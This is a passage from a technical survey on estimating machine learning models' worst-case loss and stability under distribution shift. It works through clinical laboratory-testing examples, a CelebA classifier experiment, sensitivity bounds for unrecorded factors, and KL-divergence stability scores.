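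If the solution lies on the boundary, it satisfies

G + Hδ = κδ

for some number κ that is at least as large as the greatest curvature of the quadratic in any direction. The left-hand side is the direction in which the loss rises fastest at δ. At the solution it points straight out of the permitted region, so moving along the boundary brings no gain. The requirement on κ rules out lower peaks. In most cases the evaluator can find κ by binary search, because a larger κ always gives a δ with a smaller norm.

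Suppose the changes for healthy and sick patients can have a norm of at most 1. For a given κ, the equation gives

δ_H = 0.068/(κ − 0.031) and δ_S = −0.092/(κ − 0.042).

At κ = 0.2 the norm is 0.71, which is too small, and at κ = 0.15 it is 1.03, which is slightly too large. At κ = 0.153 it is 1, and the solution is δ = (0.56, −0.83). Under this policy, doctors test 39% of healthy patients and 54% of sick ones. The predicted accuracy is 61.5% and the true accuracy is 61.8%. A search using the exact error formula ends at about (0.58, −0.81), where the accuracy differs by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

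The same method works for any single quadratic constraint, so the evaluator can allow larger changes in some directions than in others. If experts think hospitals differ mainly in how much they test, the limit can be an ellipse that allows an average change of up to 1.05 and a difference between the two groups of up to 0.5. The worst policy in that ellipse tests 13% of healthy patients and 48% of sick ones. Under this policy, the predicted error rate is 33% and the true error rate is 32%.

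Experts may find it easier to give a separate range for each parameter, but these ranges form a box instead of an ellipse. A box consists of several constraints, so the guarantee no longer applies. With two or three parameters, the evaluator can search a grid of values. With more, one option is to maximize the quadratic over an ellipse that contains the whole box. This maximum is at least as high as the quadratic's maximum over the box, but the ellipse includes larger changes, for which the quadratic may be inaccurate.

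### How far the approximation holds

A quadratic has constant curvature, so the approximation's error comes from changes in the true loss's curvature along the path from 0 to δ. For a uniform shift in one mechanism, Thams and colleagues prove that the error is at most half of ‖δ‖² times the largest change in the Hessian along that path. In the laboratory example, the Hessian falls from 0.074 at δ = 0 to 0.024 at δ = −1.05, so the bound is 2.7 percentage points. The actual error is 0.6 points. At δ = −2, the bound is 20 points and the actual error is 6.

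An evaluator can't calculate this bound directly from G and H, because the bound depends on the Hessian under distributions the evaluator hasn't observed. But it helps explain when the approximation works. Suppose a model predicts a number from a normally distributed variable, and the loss is the squared error. The approximation is exact for any shift in the variable's mean if the model is wrong by the same amount at every value, but it can be badly wrong if the model's error at one value is a poor predictor of its error at another.

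Linear models with squared error are another exact case. Suppose a model's prediction error equals half of A plus independent noise with variance 1, where A is an outside influence with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error is 1.25. The covariance of the squared error with A is 0, and its covariance with A² is 0.5, so the approximation for a shift of δ in the mean of A is

1.25 + 0.25δ².

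The direct calculation gives the same formula, because the average of (A/2)² becomes (1 + δ²)/4 and the noise still adds 1. With several outside influences, the prediction error depends on one weighted sum of them. A shift of any size that leaves this sum unchanged does not affect the loss.

This case connects the evaluation to anchor regression, which trains linear models to withstand such shifts by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty for the part of the error that the outside influences explain. For a matching set of mean shifts, this total equals the worst-case loss that the quadratic method calculates. The quadratic could also serve as a training objective for non-linear models, but it would then only approximate the worst-case loss, and Thams and colleagues leave open whether minimising it is tractable. *Towards Rigorously Tested & Reliable Machine Learning for Health*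 (Oberst, 2023) also covers both estimating a model's worst-case performance and training models to improve it.

An evaluator can also use the worst-case loss to choose between existing models. In the laboratory example with age, Thams and colleagues compare a model that uses only age with one that also uses test orders and results. The age-only model performs better only if testing falls substantially. The model with test data has the lower worst-case loss over uniform changes in log-odds of up to 1.5 in either direction.

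The approximation is less reliable when variables depend on each other in strongly non-linear ways. In another simulation, Thams and colleagues shifted the means of three normal variables on which a model's features and target depended. When the dependence was linear, both the quadratic and the weighted estimates centred on the true loss, but the weighted estimates varied more. When they added squared terms, both methods tended to underestimate the loss. Capping the largest weights made the weighted estimates vary less, but they then underestimated the loss by more than the quadratic estimates did. In a worst-case evaluation, underestimating the loss is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a low estimate may lead a hospital to deploy a model it should reject.

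### The CelebA experiment

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from face images. They first trained a generator on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick. The generator produces synthetic faces with chosen attributes. They then specified a causal graph and a set of probabilities for nine attributes, including gender, and used the generator to make the training and evaluation images. This let them generate new images under any shift and measure the classifier's true accuracy on them.

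The eight attributes other than gender could all change. Each had a separate parameter for every combination of its causes' values, which made 31 parameters. The norm of the change could be at most 2, so if the change were spread evenly, each log-odds would move by only 0.36. The researchers drew 100 evaluation sets of 1,000 images each and searched for the worst shift in each set, once with the quadratic approximation and once with importance weighting and a standard optimiser.

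| | Quadratic search | Weighted search |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| True accuracy under the shift found | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy predicted by the same method | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Average running time | 0.01 s | 2.14 s |

The quadratic search found the more harmful shift in 96% of the runs, and its predictions were much closer to the truth. The shift with the median accuracy among the 100 it found reduced accuracy by more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

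The shift raised the probability of baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered it among younger men from 37.8% to 21.4%. It also lowered the probability that a younger woman wore lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. All three changes weaken the link between gender and baldness or lipstick, which suggests that the classifier was using those attributes to recognise gender.

### Overfitting the weighted objective

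The weighted search performed worse because it fitted the noise in the evaluation data. At 91.2% accuracy, the classifier makes about 88 errors on 1,000 images. The search adjusts 31 parameters and can raise the estimated error by increasing the frequency of whatever attributes happen to be common among those 88 images. Much of that increase in error disappears on new images.

The weights multiply across attributes, so a few misclassified images can dominate the estimate. For example, if a shift makes each of an image's eight attribute values 1.5 times as likely, that image's weight is about 26. The quadratic approximation combines at most two attributes at a time, so a single image has less influence on it.

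The formula for the weighted estimate may contribute to the problem, because Thams and colleagues divide by the number of images rather than by their total weight. A search for low accuracy can therefore shift probability towards combinations of attributes that the sample lacks. This reduces the total weight of the sampled images, which lowers the estimated accuracy even if the classifier handles the missing combinations well. Dividing by the total weight would remove this effect.

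The gap between the estimated and true accuracy grew when the researchers allowed larger changes.

| Largest norm | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Quadratic estimate | Weighted estimate of the same shift | Weighted search: true accuracy | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
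| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The quadratic search found more harmful shifts than the weighted search up to a norm of 6. At norms of 8 and 10, the weighted search found more harmful shifts but greatly overestimated the harm. The most reliable procedure was to find a shift with the quadratic approximation and then estimate its effect with importance weighting. Its estimates were within about 2 percentage points of the true accuracy at every norm.

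Weighting works better in this combination because it is no longer used to choose the shift. The estimates are still slightly too pessimistic, probably because the quadratic search and the weighted estimate use the same images. Confirming the shift on fresh data would avoid this. The combination also depends on the weights being moderate. The attributes here are binary, but for a large shift in a continuous variable such as age, the weighted estimate could be too variable to be a useful check.

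The experiment gives limited evidence about other models. The 100 runs used different evaluation sets but the same classifier and original distribution, so the 96% figure describes repeated samples from one problem. The researchers also chose the causal graph and recorded every attribute that could change, which an evaluator with real data can rarely do.

The generator produced the synthetic images in the same way before and after each shift, so the experiment could change how often women in the pictures wore glasses, but not how a woman with glasses looked. A new camera or different lighting could alter the images without changing any recorded attribute, and the evaluator would have no parameter to describe that change.

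## Bounding the loss when a changing factor is not recorded

Every calculation so far needs a record of whatever changes, or of variables that can stand in for it, but often no such record exists. For example, a doctor may order the laboratory test because of a suspicion that nobody writes down. Reweighting by age and disease may then give the wrong error rate, as with the unrecorded fever in the earlier example.

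Suppose again that the model moves to the hospital that tests everyone. The original records contain no results for untested patients, so they fit all of the following assumptions equally well.

| Average result if untested patients had been tested | Possible reason | Error rate under universal testing |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for tested patients with the same disease status | Suspicion has no relation to the result | 38% |
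| One unit lower | Doctors suspect patients with a fever, which goes with higher results | 27% |
| One unit higher | Doctors skip the test for patients with a chronic condition that raises the result | 46% |

More records of the same kind would not help choose between these assumptions. The error rate is partially identified, meaning the data and the accepted assumptions limit it to a range but do not determine its exact value. The evaluator can report that range and use its upper end as the worst-case loss.

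An estimate that ignores hidden factors can easily be too optimistic. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, tested GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems and on altered versions of them. They used the original problems to estimate performance on the altered ones, adjusting for the differences that a model could detect in the text. The estimates were too optimistic, more so for alterations that changed the logic of a problem than for those that changed only surface details such as numbers.

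### Limiting how much any case's weight can change

In the simplest procedure, the evaluator assumes only that no kind of case becomes more than Γ times as common or less than 1/Γ times as common. The evaluator doesn't need to describe the hidden factor. Every weight then lies between 1/Γ and Γ, and Γ = 1 means that the mix of cases doesn't change.

With 0–1 loss and an original error rate e, the bound takes two steps. Each wrong prediction has a weight of at most Γ, so the new error rate cannot exceed Γe. Each correct prediction has a weight of at least 1/Γ, so at least (1 − e)/Γ of the new cases are correct. The worst-case error rate is therefore the smaller of

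Γe and 1 − (1 − e)/Γ.

The same reasoning with errors and correct predictions exchanged gives the lowest possible error rate.

| Γ | Range if the original error rate is 25% | Range if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 21% to 30% | 4% to 6% |
| 1.5 | 17% to 38% | 3% to 8% |
| 2 | 13% to 50% | 3% to 10% |
| 3 | 8% to 75% | 2% to 15% |

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, derive the worst case for other losses. It gives weight Γ to the cases with the highest losses and 1/Γ to the rest. Since the weights must average 1, the share p of cases with the higher weight satisfies

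pΓ + (1 − p)/Γ = 1, so p = 1/(Γ + 1).

At Γ = 1.5, the worst 40% of cases receive the higher weight. In the laboratory example, this group includes all the errors, which make up 25% of cases, so its average loss is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. The worst-case loss is 1/Γ times the overall average loss plus (1 − 1/Γ) times this group's average loss, or 0.167 + 0.208 = 0.375, as in the table.

Unlike the subpopulation method, this bound lets the weights depend on whether the model was wrong, because an unrecorded factor could coincide exactly with the errors, though few will. Suppose 20% of patients have some unrecorded condition, and the model errs on 45% of them and 20% of the others. If the condition becomes 1.5 times as common, the error rate rises from 25% to 27.5%, far less than the 38% that the bound allows.

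Sahoo and colleagues designed their method for training models on unrepresentative samples. One of their examples is the Epic Sepsis Model, whose AUROC was 0.63 at Michigan Medicine, compared with the 0.73 its developer had reported. Patients at different hospitals may differ in recorded and unrecorded ways, so Sahoo and colleagues recommend using Γ only for differences that the recorded variables do not explain. A smaller Γ is then usually enough.

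In the laboratory example, the evaluator can treat universal testing as a known change. Γ then limits only how far the results of all healthy patients may differ from those of the tested healthy patients, and likewise for the sick. At Γ = 1.5, the model errs on 54% to 79% of healthy patients and 4% to 10% of sick patients, for an overall error rate of 29% to 45%. At Γ = 2, the overall range is 21% to 49%, wide enough to include the error rates under all three assumptions in the first table.

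### Judging Γ

Experts may be able to say how common a hidden group is, even though few could name a value for Γ. If doctors strongly suspect illness in 20% of patients at the original hospital, and that share could be anywhere from 10% to 40% elsewhere, Γ must be at least 2. The evaluator should also check the share of patients outside the group. Even a fall from 90% to 80% in the group's share requires a Γ of at least 2, because it doubles the share of everyone else.

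A recorded variable can help analysts choose a value for Γ. In the earlier example of importance weighting, older patients had a weight of 2.5, so Γ would have had to be 2.5 if nobody had recorded age. Experts can then judge whether the hidden factor is likely to vary more or less than age does. Lin and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, in which analysts leave out recorded features and measure the effect.

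Their own bound limits the hidden factor's average influence instead of its largest effect on any weight. The error in the estimated loss is at most

ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

Here σ is the typical size of the part of the loss that recorded variables do not predict, and ν is the root mean square of the weights based on those variables. The evaluator can estimate both from data, but has to judge C_Y², C_D² and ρ. C_Y² is the share of the unpredicted variation in loss that the hidden factor would explain, C_D² is the proportion by which it would raise the mean squared weight, and ρ is the correlation between its effects on the loss and on the weights. For a model with 25% error and no adjustment for recorded variables, σ is 0.43 and ν is 1. If C_Y² is 0.1, C_D² is 0.2 and ρ is 1, its highest value, the hidden factor can add at most 6 percentage points to the error.

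No default strength suits every problem. When Lin and colleagues trained models against this bound, the best assumed value of ρ · C_Y · C_D was about 0.8 for one dataset and 0.06 for another. Larger values eventually made performance worse. Values of Γ don't always transfer between studies, because papers define it differently. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026), for instance, uses it to limit a ratio of the odds of receiving a treatment. Doubling the odds raises a probability from 50% to 67%, a factor of only 1.33.

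### Using proxies for the hidden factor

A hidden factor often affects recorded variables, which can then serve as proxies for it. For example, nobody records how cautious a clinician is, but the number of scans the clinician orders may partly reflect it. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, show when proxies can replace a hidden factor A when calculating a worst-case squared error. They assume that all relationships are linear, that no other variable in the graph causes A, and that each proxy is a multiple of A plus independent noise. The second assumption excludes a clinician's suspicion about a particular patient, because the patient's disease partly causes it. The assumption might hold for a clinician's general caution or a patient's socioeconomic status.

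The linear example from the previous section shows what can go wrong with one proxy. There, the prediction error is half of A plus noise, and A contributes 0.25 to the average squared error of 1.25. If the mean square of A rises from 1 to 5, its contribution rises to 1.25 and the loss to 2.25. Suppose, however, that the evaluator has only a proxy W, equal to A plus noise with variance 1. The part of the squared error that W explains is the squared covariance of W with the prediction error, divided by the variance of W:

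0.5²/2 = 0.125.

Treating W as if it were A gives a worst-case loss of 1.25 + 4 × 0.125 = 1.75, which is too low.

The evaluator could correct the figure if they knew what share of W's variance comes from A. Here the share is half, so the explained part should be twice as large. But the evaluator cannot work out this share from one proxy. Oberst and colleagues give an example in which the same data fit every share from 6% to 100%, so the correction could multiply the explained part by anything from 1 to about 17.

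A second proxy, Z, with its own independent noise, solves the problem. The evaluator multiplies the prediction error's covariance with W by its covariance with Z, then divides by the covariance between W and Z. In the example this gives 0.5 × 0.5/1 = 0.25, the correct contribution, because independent noise does not affect any of the three covariances. If the proxies share noise, perhaps because the same person entered both, the covariance between them is too high. Shared noise of variance 0.5 would lower the estimated worst-case loss from the correct 2.25 to 1.92. If there are several hidden factors, both proxies must also respond to all of them.

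If the relationships are linear, the evaluator needs only variances and covariances and does not have to assume that the variables are normally distributed. Linearity also lets the evaluator calculate losses for values of A that never occurred in the data, which reweighting cannot do. But the evaluator cannot check from the data whether the relationships stay linear at those values. The result applies to squared error, so it does not directly bound the error rate of a diagnostic model.

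Oberst and colleagues tried their training method on air pollution in five Chinese cities, with temperature as the proxy. They trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth, which gave 20 cases. In 11 of them, tuning resulted in no protection against shifts. In the other nine, protection reduced the mean squared error only from 0.537 to 0.531. Targeting the protection with the test season's temperatures reduced the error to 0.525. The experiment compares trained models, so it does not show how accurate a worst-case estimate for an existing model would be.

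### Bounds from a marked causal graph

A causal graph can narrow the range without assuming linearity. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) start with a graph that uses double-headed arrows to connect variables with a hidden common cause. They mark each variable whose mechanism may differ between a source site, which supplies data, and the target site, where the model will be used. The worst-case loss is the highest loss under any causal model that reproduces the data from every source site and keeps the unmarked mechanisms the same at the target. They call the task of bounding this loss partial transportability. For discrete variables, they prove that the bound is tight, so no lower figure would be safe.

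In the laboratory example, the graph has a double-headed arrow between the test order and the result, and a mark on the test order. The original hospital leaves half of its patients untested, and tested patients whom the model gets wrong make up 12% of all patients. If the target hospital tests everyone, the model could be wrong about anywhere from none to all of the patients whom the original hospital left untested, so the error rate lies between 12% and 62%. Records from a hospital that tests more people would narrow this range, provided that its hidden factors and laboratory work in the same way.

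Jalaldoust and colleagues' smallest example shows how much the possible causal models can differ. It has one binary feature X, a binary outcome Y and a hidden common cause. The target shares Y's mechanism with the first source site and X's mechanism with the second. According to their equations, a classifier that predicts the opposite of X is wrong in about 10% of cases at the first site and 5% at the second. One causal model that fits the data divides the cases into three groups.

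| Group | Share of cases | X at the first site | Possible X at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is 0 whatever X is | 72% | 1 | 0 |
| Y is 1 whatever X is | 18% | 0 | 1 for most |
| Y equals X | 10% | Either | 0 |

At the first site, the classifier is right about the first two groups because the hidden cause happens to pair them with the opposite value of X. At the target, this pairing can reverse, as long as X equals 1 in 14% of cases, as it does at the second site. The classifier is then wrong in about 96% of cases.

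For this classifier, Jalaldoust and colleagues used a gradient-based search over neural networks and report a worst-case error of only 18%. Their equations allow the much higher figure, so the search probably stopped too early. For small discrete problems, the evaluator can avoid this by solving the linear programme exactly, with the group shares as unknowns. For larger problems, it is safer to treat the search result as a loss that could occur, not as an upper limit.

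The searches can still find weaknesses that don't show up in the source data. In one simulation, a classifier that used a feature whose mechanism could change had error rates of 1% and 4% at the source sites and 90% at the worst target found. Another classifier had error rates of 3% and 5% at the source sites and about 5% at the worst target found. In a test on coloured images of handwritten digits, colour matched the correct label in 90% of cases at one source and 80% at the other, but this relationship could change at the target. The search found a worst-case error of 95% for an ordinary classifier, 90% and 65% for two trained to be robust, and 25% for one trained on greyscale images.

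### Changes in directions never seen before

Data from several sites help only with the kinds of change that occurred between those sites. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* calculates the loss from other changes in a linear setting. The features are noise plus a shift that differs between sites. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus its own noise, which may be correlated with the features' noise because of hidden common causes. The true weights are the same everywhere, but the training data determine them only in directions in which the features have shifted. In other directions, many weights fit the data.

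Suppose there are two features and only the first has shifted between past sites. The data show that its true weight is 3. Experts say the two weights have a norm of at most 5, so the second lies between −4 and 4. An existing model gives the second feature a weight of 1. If that feature shifts by a at a new site, the model's prediction error could change by as much as (4 + 1)a, adding up to 25a² to the average squared error. If the model ignored the second feature, the shift would add at most 16a².

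In general, even the best possible model has a worst-case loss of at least C²γ′ plus its worst-case loss from the familiar kinds of shift. C is the largest possible norm of the unknown part of the weights (4 in the example), and γ′ is the largest mean squared shift in each new direction. Without the experts' limit on the weights, the worst-case loss could be infinite.

In the paper's simulations, anchor regression was close to optimal when the test shifts resembled the training shifts. With new kinds of shift, its worst-case loss rose much more steeply than that of a method designed for them, which stayed close to the theoretical limit. The paper also reports an experiment on gene activity with 28 prediction tasks, each using three other genes as features. The training data included data from disabling one of these three genes, and the test mixtures also included data from disabling the others.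 Anchor regression was among the best methods when the test contained no new kinds of shift, but when it did, anchor regression did worse than ordinary least squares, which is not designed to be robust. A low worst-case loss over familiar shifts is therefore weak evidence that the loss will be low over unfamiliar ones.

### When the range is too wide to guide a decision

A range can settle a decision only if all of it lies on one side of the acceptable limit. Suppose the hospital that tests everyone accepts an error rate of up to 40%. The estimate of 38%, which ignores hidden factors, is acceptable, but the range at Γ = 1.5 runs from 29% to 45%. A cautious hospital would reject the model, even though it may be good enough. An upper end of 50% is even less useful, because a coin toss has the same error rate. The upper end reaches 50% at Γ = 2 for a model with 25% error, but only at Γ = 10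 for a model with 5% error.

An evaluator can still choose between two models when their error ranges are wide. Under universal testing and Γ = 1.2, the existing model errs on 34% to 41% of patients, and the version with its cut-off at 0 errs on 26% to 37%. These ranges overlap, but any hidden factor affects both models at once because both are applied to the same patients. The evaluator can therefore bound the difference in error directly, which shows that the version with its cut-off at 0 is better by 1 to 13 percentage points. It remains better for any Γ up to about 1.26.

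Otherwise, the evaluator needs new data. In the laboratory example, the 50-point range from the causal graph comes entirely from the untested patients. If the original hospital tested a random sample of 200 of them, the evaluator could replace the range with an estimate with a standard error below 2 percentage points.

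## Finding the smallest change that makes a model unacceptable

The methods described so far start from a set of plausible changes and look for the highest loss within it. An evaluator can also start from an unacceptable loss and look for the smallest change that would cause it. The size of that change is the model's stability. This approach suits a hospital that knows it would stop using the model if the error rate reached 40%, perhaps because an older warning score does no worse than that, but has no idea how much testing policies could change.

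Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that analysts find it easier to set a tolerable error or financial loss than a tolerable size of shift, because they can draw on past data and knowledge of their field. Like a worst-case loss, a stability score needs no data from the new setting. Yu and colleagues list it among the properties an evaluator can assess in advance.

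Both approaches describe the same curve, which relates worst-case loss to the size of the change. If the worst-case loss over all changes of size 0.05 or less is 40%, then the smallest change that produces a loss of 40% has size 0.05. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a maximum size, but still has to decide what may change and how to measure the change.

### The nearest harmful distribution

Namkoong and colleagues measure the change from P to Q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

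KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)],

which is the average logarithm of the importance weights under the new distribution. It is zero if the distributions are the same and infinite if Q contains cases that cannot occur under P. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For a loss limit t, the stability is

I(t) = min KL(Q‖P) subject to E_Q[ℓ] ≥ t.

With w for the weight Q/P, the quantity to minimise is E_P[w log w]. The weights must average 1, and the weighted loss must reach t. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero for each case gives log w = λℓ + a constant, so the weight grows exponentially with the loss:

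w = e^(λℓ) / E_P[e^(λℓ)].

The evaluator then only has to find one number, λ, by maximising λt − log E_P[e^(λℓ)]. The maximum is I(t).

In the laboratory example, the error rate has to rise from 25% to 40%. The odds of an error go from 1:3 to 2:3, so each wrong prediction must count twice as much as each right one. The weights are 1.6 for errors and 0.8 for correct predictions, and the stability is

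0.4 · log 1.6 + 0.6 · log 0.8 ≈ 0.054 nats.

The same number, 0.054, appears in the theory of large deviations, where it bounds the chance of an unlucky sample. The chance that a random sample of m patients from the original hospital has an error rate of 40% or more is at most e^(−0.054m), or about 0.4% for 100 patients. This bound covers only sampling luck, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a hospital is to change its practice.

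### Separating equally accurate models

With 0–1 loss and no restriction on the shift, stability is calculated from only the error rate and the limit, so it provides no information about the model beyond its error rate. Every model with 25% error has a stability of 0.054 here, whether it relies heavily on test orders or ignores them.

Restricting the change to the testing policy restores the distinction. The evaluator replaces each patient's loss with the expected loss for patients who have the same disease status and the same decision about testing. A test raises the expected loss by 0.69 for a healthy patient and lowers it by 0.93 for a sick one. The nearest harmful policy therefore adds 0.69λ to the log-odds of a test for healthy patients and subtracts 0.93λ for sick ones. The error rate reaches 40% at λ = 0.97, when doctors test 42% of healthy patients and 52% of sick ones. The divergence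 averages 0.074 over the two groups.

The table compares this model with the version whose cut-off is 0 and with a model that doesn't use the test. The model without the test errs on 25% of patients, regardless of their disease status or whether the test was ordered.

| Model | Original error rate | Stability, any shift | Stability, testing policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 25% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
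| Cut-off at 0 | 29% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| No use of the test | 25% | 0.05 | No policy reaches 40% |

The version with its cut-off at 0 is less accurate at the original hospital but more stable when the testing policy changes. The unrestricted score cannot show this, because it always ranks models by accuracy.

Namkoong and colleagues found a similar reversal in the US National Health Interview Survey. They trained three models on 2015 data to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks, and set the limit for acceptable error at 44%, about three times the original rate. They let the distribution of a few core variables change, including health status, years of education and home visits by health professionals, and held the distribution of everything else fixed given those variables. The unrestricted figures below follow from the error rates.

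| Model | Test error | Stability, any shift | Stability, core variables only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees (LightGBM) | 14.9% | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.23 | 0.71 |

In the years up to 2018, the boosted trees became much less accurate, while the other two models did not. The boosted trees had relied too much on the number of home visits, which changed substantially. The score therefore identified the fragile model from 2015 data alone, but the sizes of the gaps between scores were misleading, since logistic regression scored far higher than the random forest and the two performed similarly in later years. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that even the restricted score may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

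As in the search for the worst-case subpopulation, the evaluator has to shift testing within each disease group. If the test order is the only variable, the error rate cannot exceed 27%, so the laboratory model would appear perfectly stable at a limit of 40%.

### The smallest uniform change

An evaluator who has a shift function can measure stability as a value of the function's parameter instead of in nats. For the uniform change s = δ used by Thams and colleagues, the error rate reaches 40% at δ = −2.12, where doctors test 4% of healthy patients and 25% of sick ones. No uniform increase in testing reaches the 40% limit, because the error rate is only 38% when everyone is tested. A single distance would not show that the direction of the change matters.

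The loss can fall before it rises, so the search should start at zero and move outwards in both directions. The quadratic approximation puts the breach at −1.70 instead of −2.12, and wrongly predicts a second breach at +2.35.

The uniform change at −2.12 has a divergence of 0.34 nats, more than four times that of the nearest harmful policy. A hospital that expects only the overall amount of testing to vary would therefore consider the model much more stable than would a hospital that also expects changes in which patients doctors select for testing.

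### The s-value

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) converts the same distance to a scale from 0 to 1. The s-value is e^(−KL), where KL is the distance to the nearest distribution under which a chosen quantity equals zero. Gupta and Rothenhäusler designed it for findings such as a regression coefficient or a treatment effect, whose sign might differ elsewhere. For a predictive model, the quantity can be the average loss minus the limit. An s-value near 1 then means that a tiny change in the distribution can bring the average loss to the limit, while 0 means that no reweighting of the data can. The laboratory model has an s-value of 0.95 if anything can change and 0.93 if only the testing policy can.

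For small changes, the s-value is approximately

exp(−gap² / (2 · variance)),

where the gap is the distance from the present average to the value in question. If two models have the same average squared error, for example, the one whose errors vary more between cases is less stable. The formula is exact for normally distributed quantities. In the laboratory example, it corresponds to a divergence of 0.060, close to the true 0.054.

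A directional s-value allows only the distribution of chosen variables to change. Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate it with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with almost the same regression line and p-value. In the first, the points scatter around a straight line. The slope has an s-value of 0.465 if anything can change, but 0 if only the horizontal variable can. In the second, the points follow a curve, so the slope depends on which part of the curve the data cover, and both s-values are 0.63. In the fourth, a single point determines the slope, but both s-values are 0, the best possible result, because reweighting cannot add new values.

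An evaluator can also use directional scores to decide what to ask a new site. In data from a US job-training experiment, the estimated effect on earnings was most sensitive to age, education and previous earnings. Gupta and Rothenhäusler split the data into two groups with very different estimated effects, about +$1,640 and −$850. They added a few people from the first group to the second, then reweighted this combined sample to match the averages of the rest of the first group, the target group, on those three variables. The reweighted estimate was closer to the target group's effect than the unweighted estimate was.

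Gupta and Rothenhäusler intend s-values mainly for ranking. They suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but note that a threshold should depend on the expected shift. The 0.6 threshold works poorly for error rates. With unrestricted shifts, a model with 25% error would avoid the warning only if the hospital tolerated an error rate of about 73%.

### Estimating stability from a sample

To estimate stability, Namkoong and colleagues replace the average in the formula with a sample average and maximise

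λt − log[(1/n) Σ e^(λℓᵢ)].

The smallest change that makes a model unacceptable is easy to compute, but the estimate can be imprecise. If a sample of 100 patients contains 25 errors, the standard error of the error rate is 4.3 percentage points. With a limit of 40% on the error rate, the estimated stability is 0.054, but it falls to 0.026 if the error rate is one standard error higher and rises to 0.096 if it is one standard error lower.

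When losses have no upper bound, as with squared errors or costs, and the limit is high, a few very large losses dominate the average of e^(λℓ), and a sample may contain none of them. Namkoong and colleagues study losses whose upper tail falls off roughly like e^(−σℓ). The error of the estimate shrinks like n^(−1/2) for limits close to the average and like n^(−α/(σt)) for higher limits, where α, between ½ and 1, describes the shape of the tail. With α close to 1 and σt = 4, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data instead of four times. They prove that no other estimator can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

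A restricted analysis also needs a model of the expected loss given the variables that may change. In the health survey, Namkoong and colleagues fitted a separate machine-learning model for this and treated its predictions as the true values. If such a model pulls extreme predictions towards the average, the stability score is too high.

### Moving cases as well as reweighting them

Reweighting cannot represent a faulty analyser or a new coding error, because these produce records unlike any in the data. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, let the evaluator change the cases themselves as well as their weights. Each case starts with a weight of 1. Moving its features by a squared distance d and changing its weight to w costs

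θ₁ · w · d + θ₂ · (w log w − w + 1).

A model's stability is the smallest average penalty for changing the data enough to bring the weighted loss up to the limit. The labels cannot change. θ₁ and θ₂ set the penalties for moving and reweighting data points, and Blanchet and colleagues keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ constant so that lowering one penalty raises the other.

If θ₁ is infinite, no case can move and the score is θ₂ times the KL stability. If θ₂ is infinite, all weights stay at 1 and only the features can change. In the laboratory example, if only the results of tested patients can move, the smallest change that produces 40% error pushes correctly classified patients across the cut-off, starting with the closest. Everyone within about 1.2 standard deviations of the cut-off would have to cross, so small measurement errors alone could not make this model unacceptable.

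For models such as neural networks, the algorithm alternates between the cases and a number h, the reward for each unit of loss:

1. Start with the original features and h = 1.
2. For each case, take several gradient steps that change the features to increase h · loss − θ₁ · d. Call the value reached M.
3. Weight each case in proportion to exp(M/θ₂). Raise h if the weighted average loss is below the limit, and lower it if the loss is above.
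4. Repeat until the loss settles at the limit.

The final cases and weights describe the most harmful nearby distribution. With 0–1 loss, the best M is h minus the penalty for moving the case to the nearest point that the model gets wrong, or zero if that penalty exceeds h. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the right answer only if step 2 finds nearly the best move for each case. If it misses a harmful move with a small penalty, M is too low and the model appears more stable than it is.

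Blanchet and colleagues first tried the method on 200 artificial points in two classes, raising the average cross-entropy loss of a logistic regression from 0.1 to 0.5. With reweighting only, a few points near the boundary received very large weights. With movement only, many points had to move far. With θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.4, the points moved moderately and the weights were more even.

They then evaluated neural networks that predict whether Californians earn more than $50,000, using 2,000 people for training and 2,000 for evaluation. Two robust training methods gave more stable models than ordinary training. Adversarial training, which prepares a model for altered features, did best when changing cases' features counted as a small change. A method that gives more weight to high-loss cases during training did best when reweighting cases counted as a small change. The pattern was similar for models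 predicting public health insurance coverage and for models predicting deaths among 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil. So a model that resists one kind of change may still be vulnerable to another.

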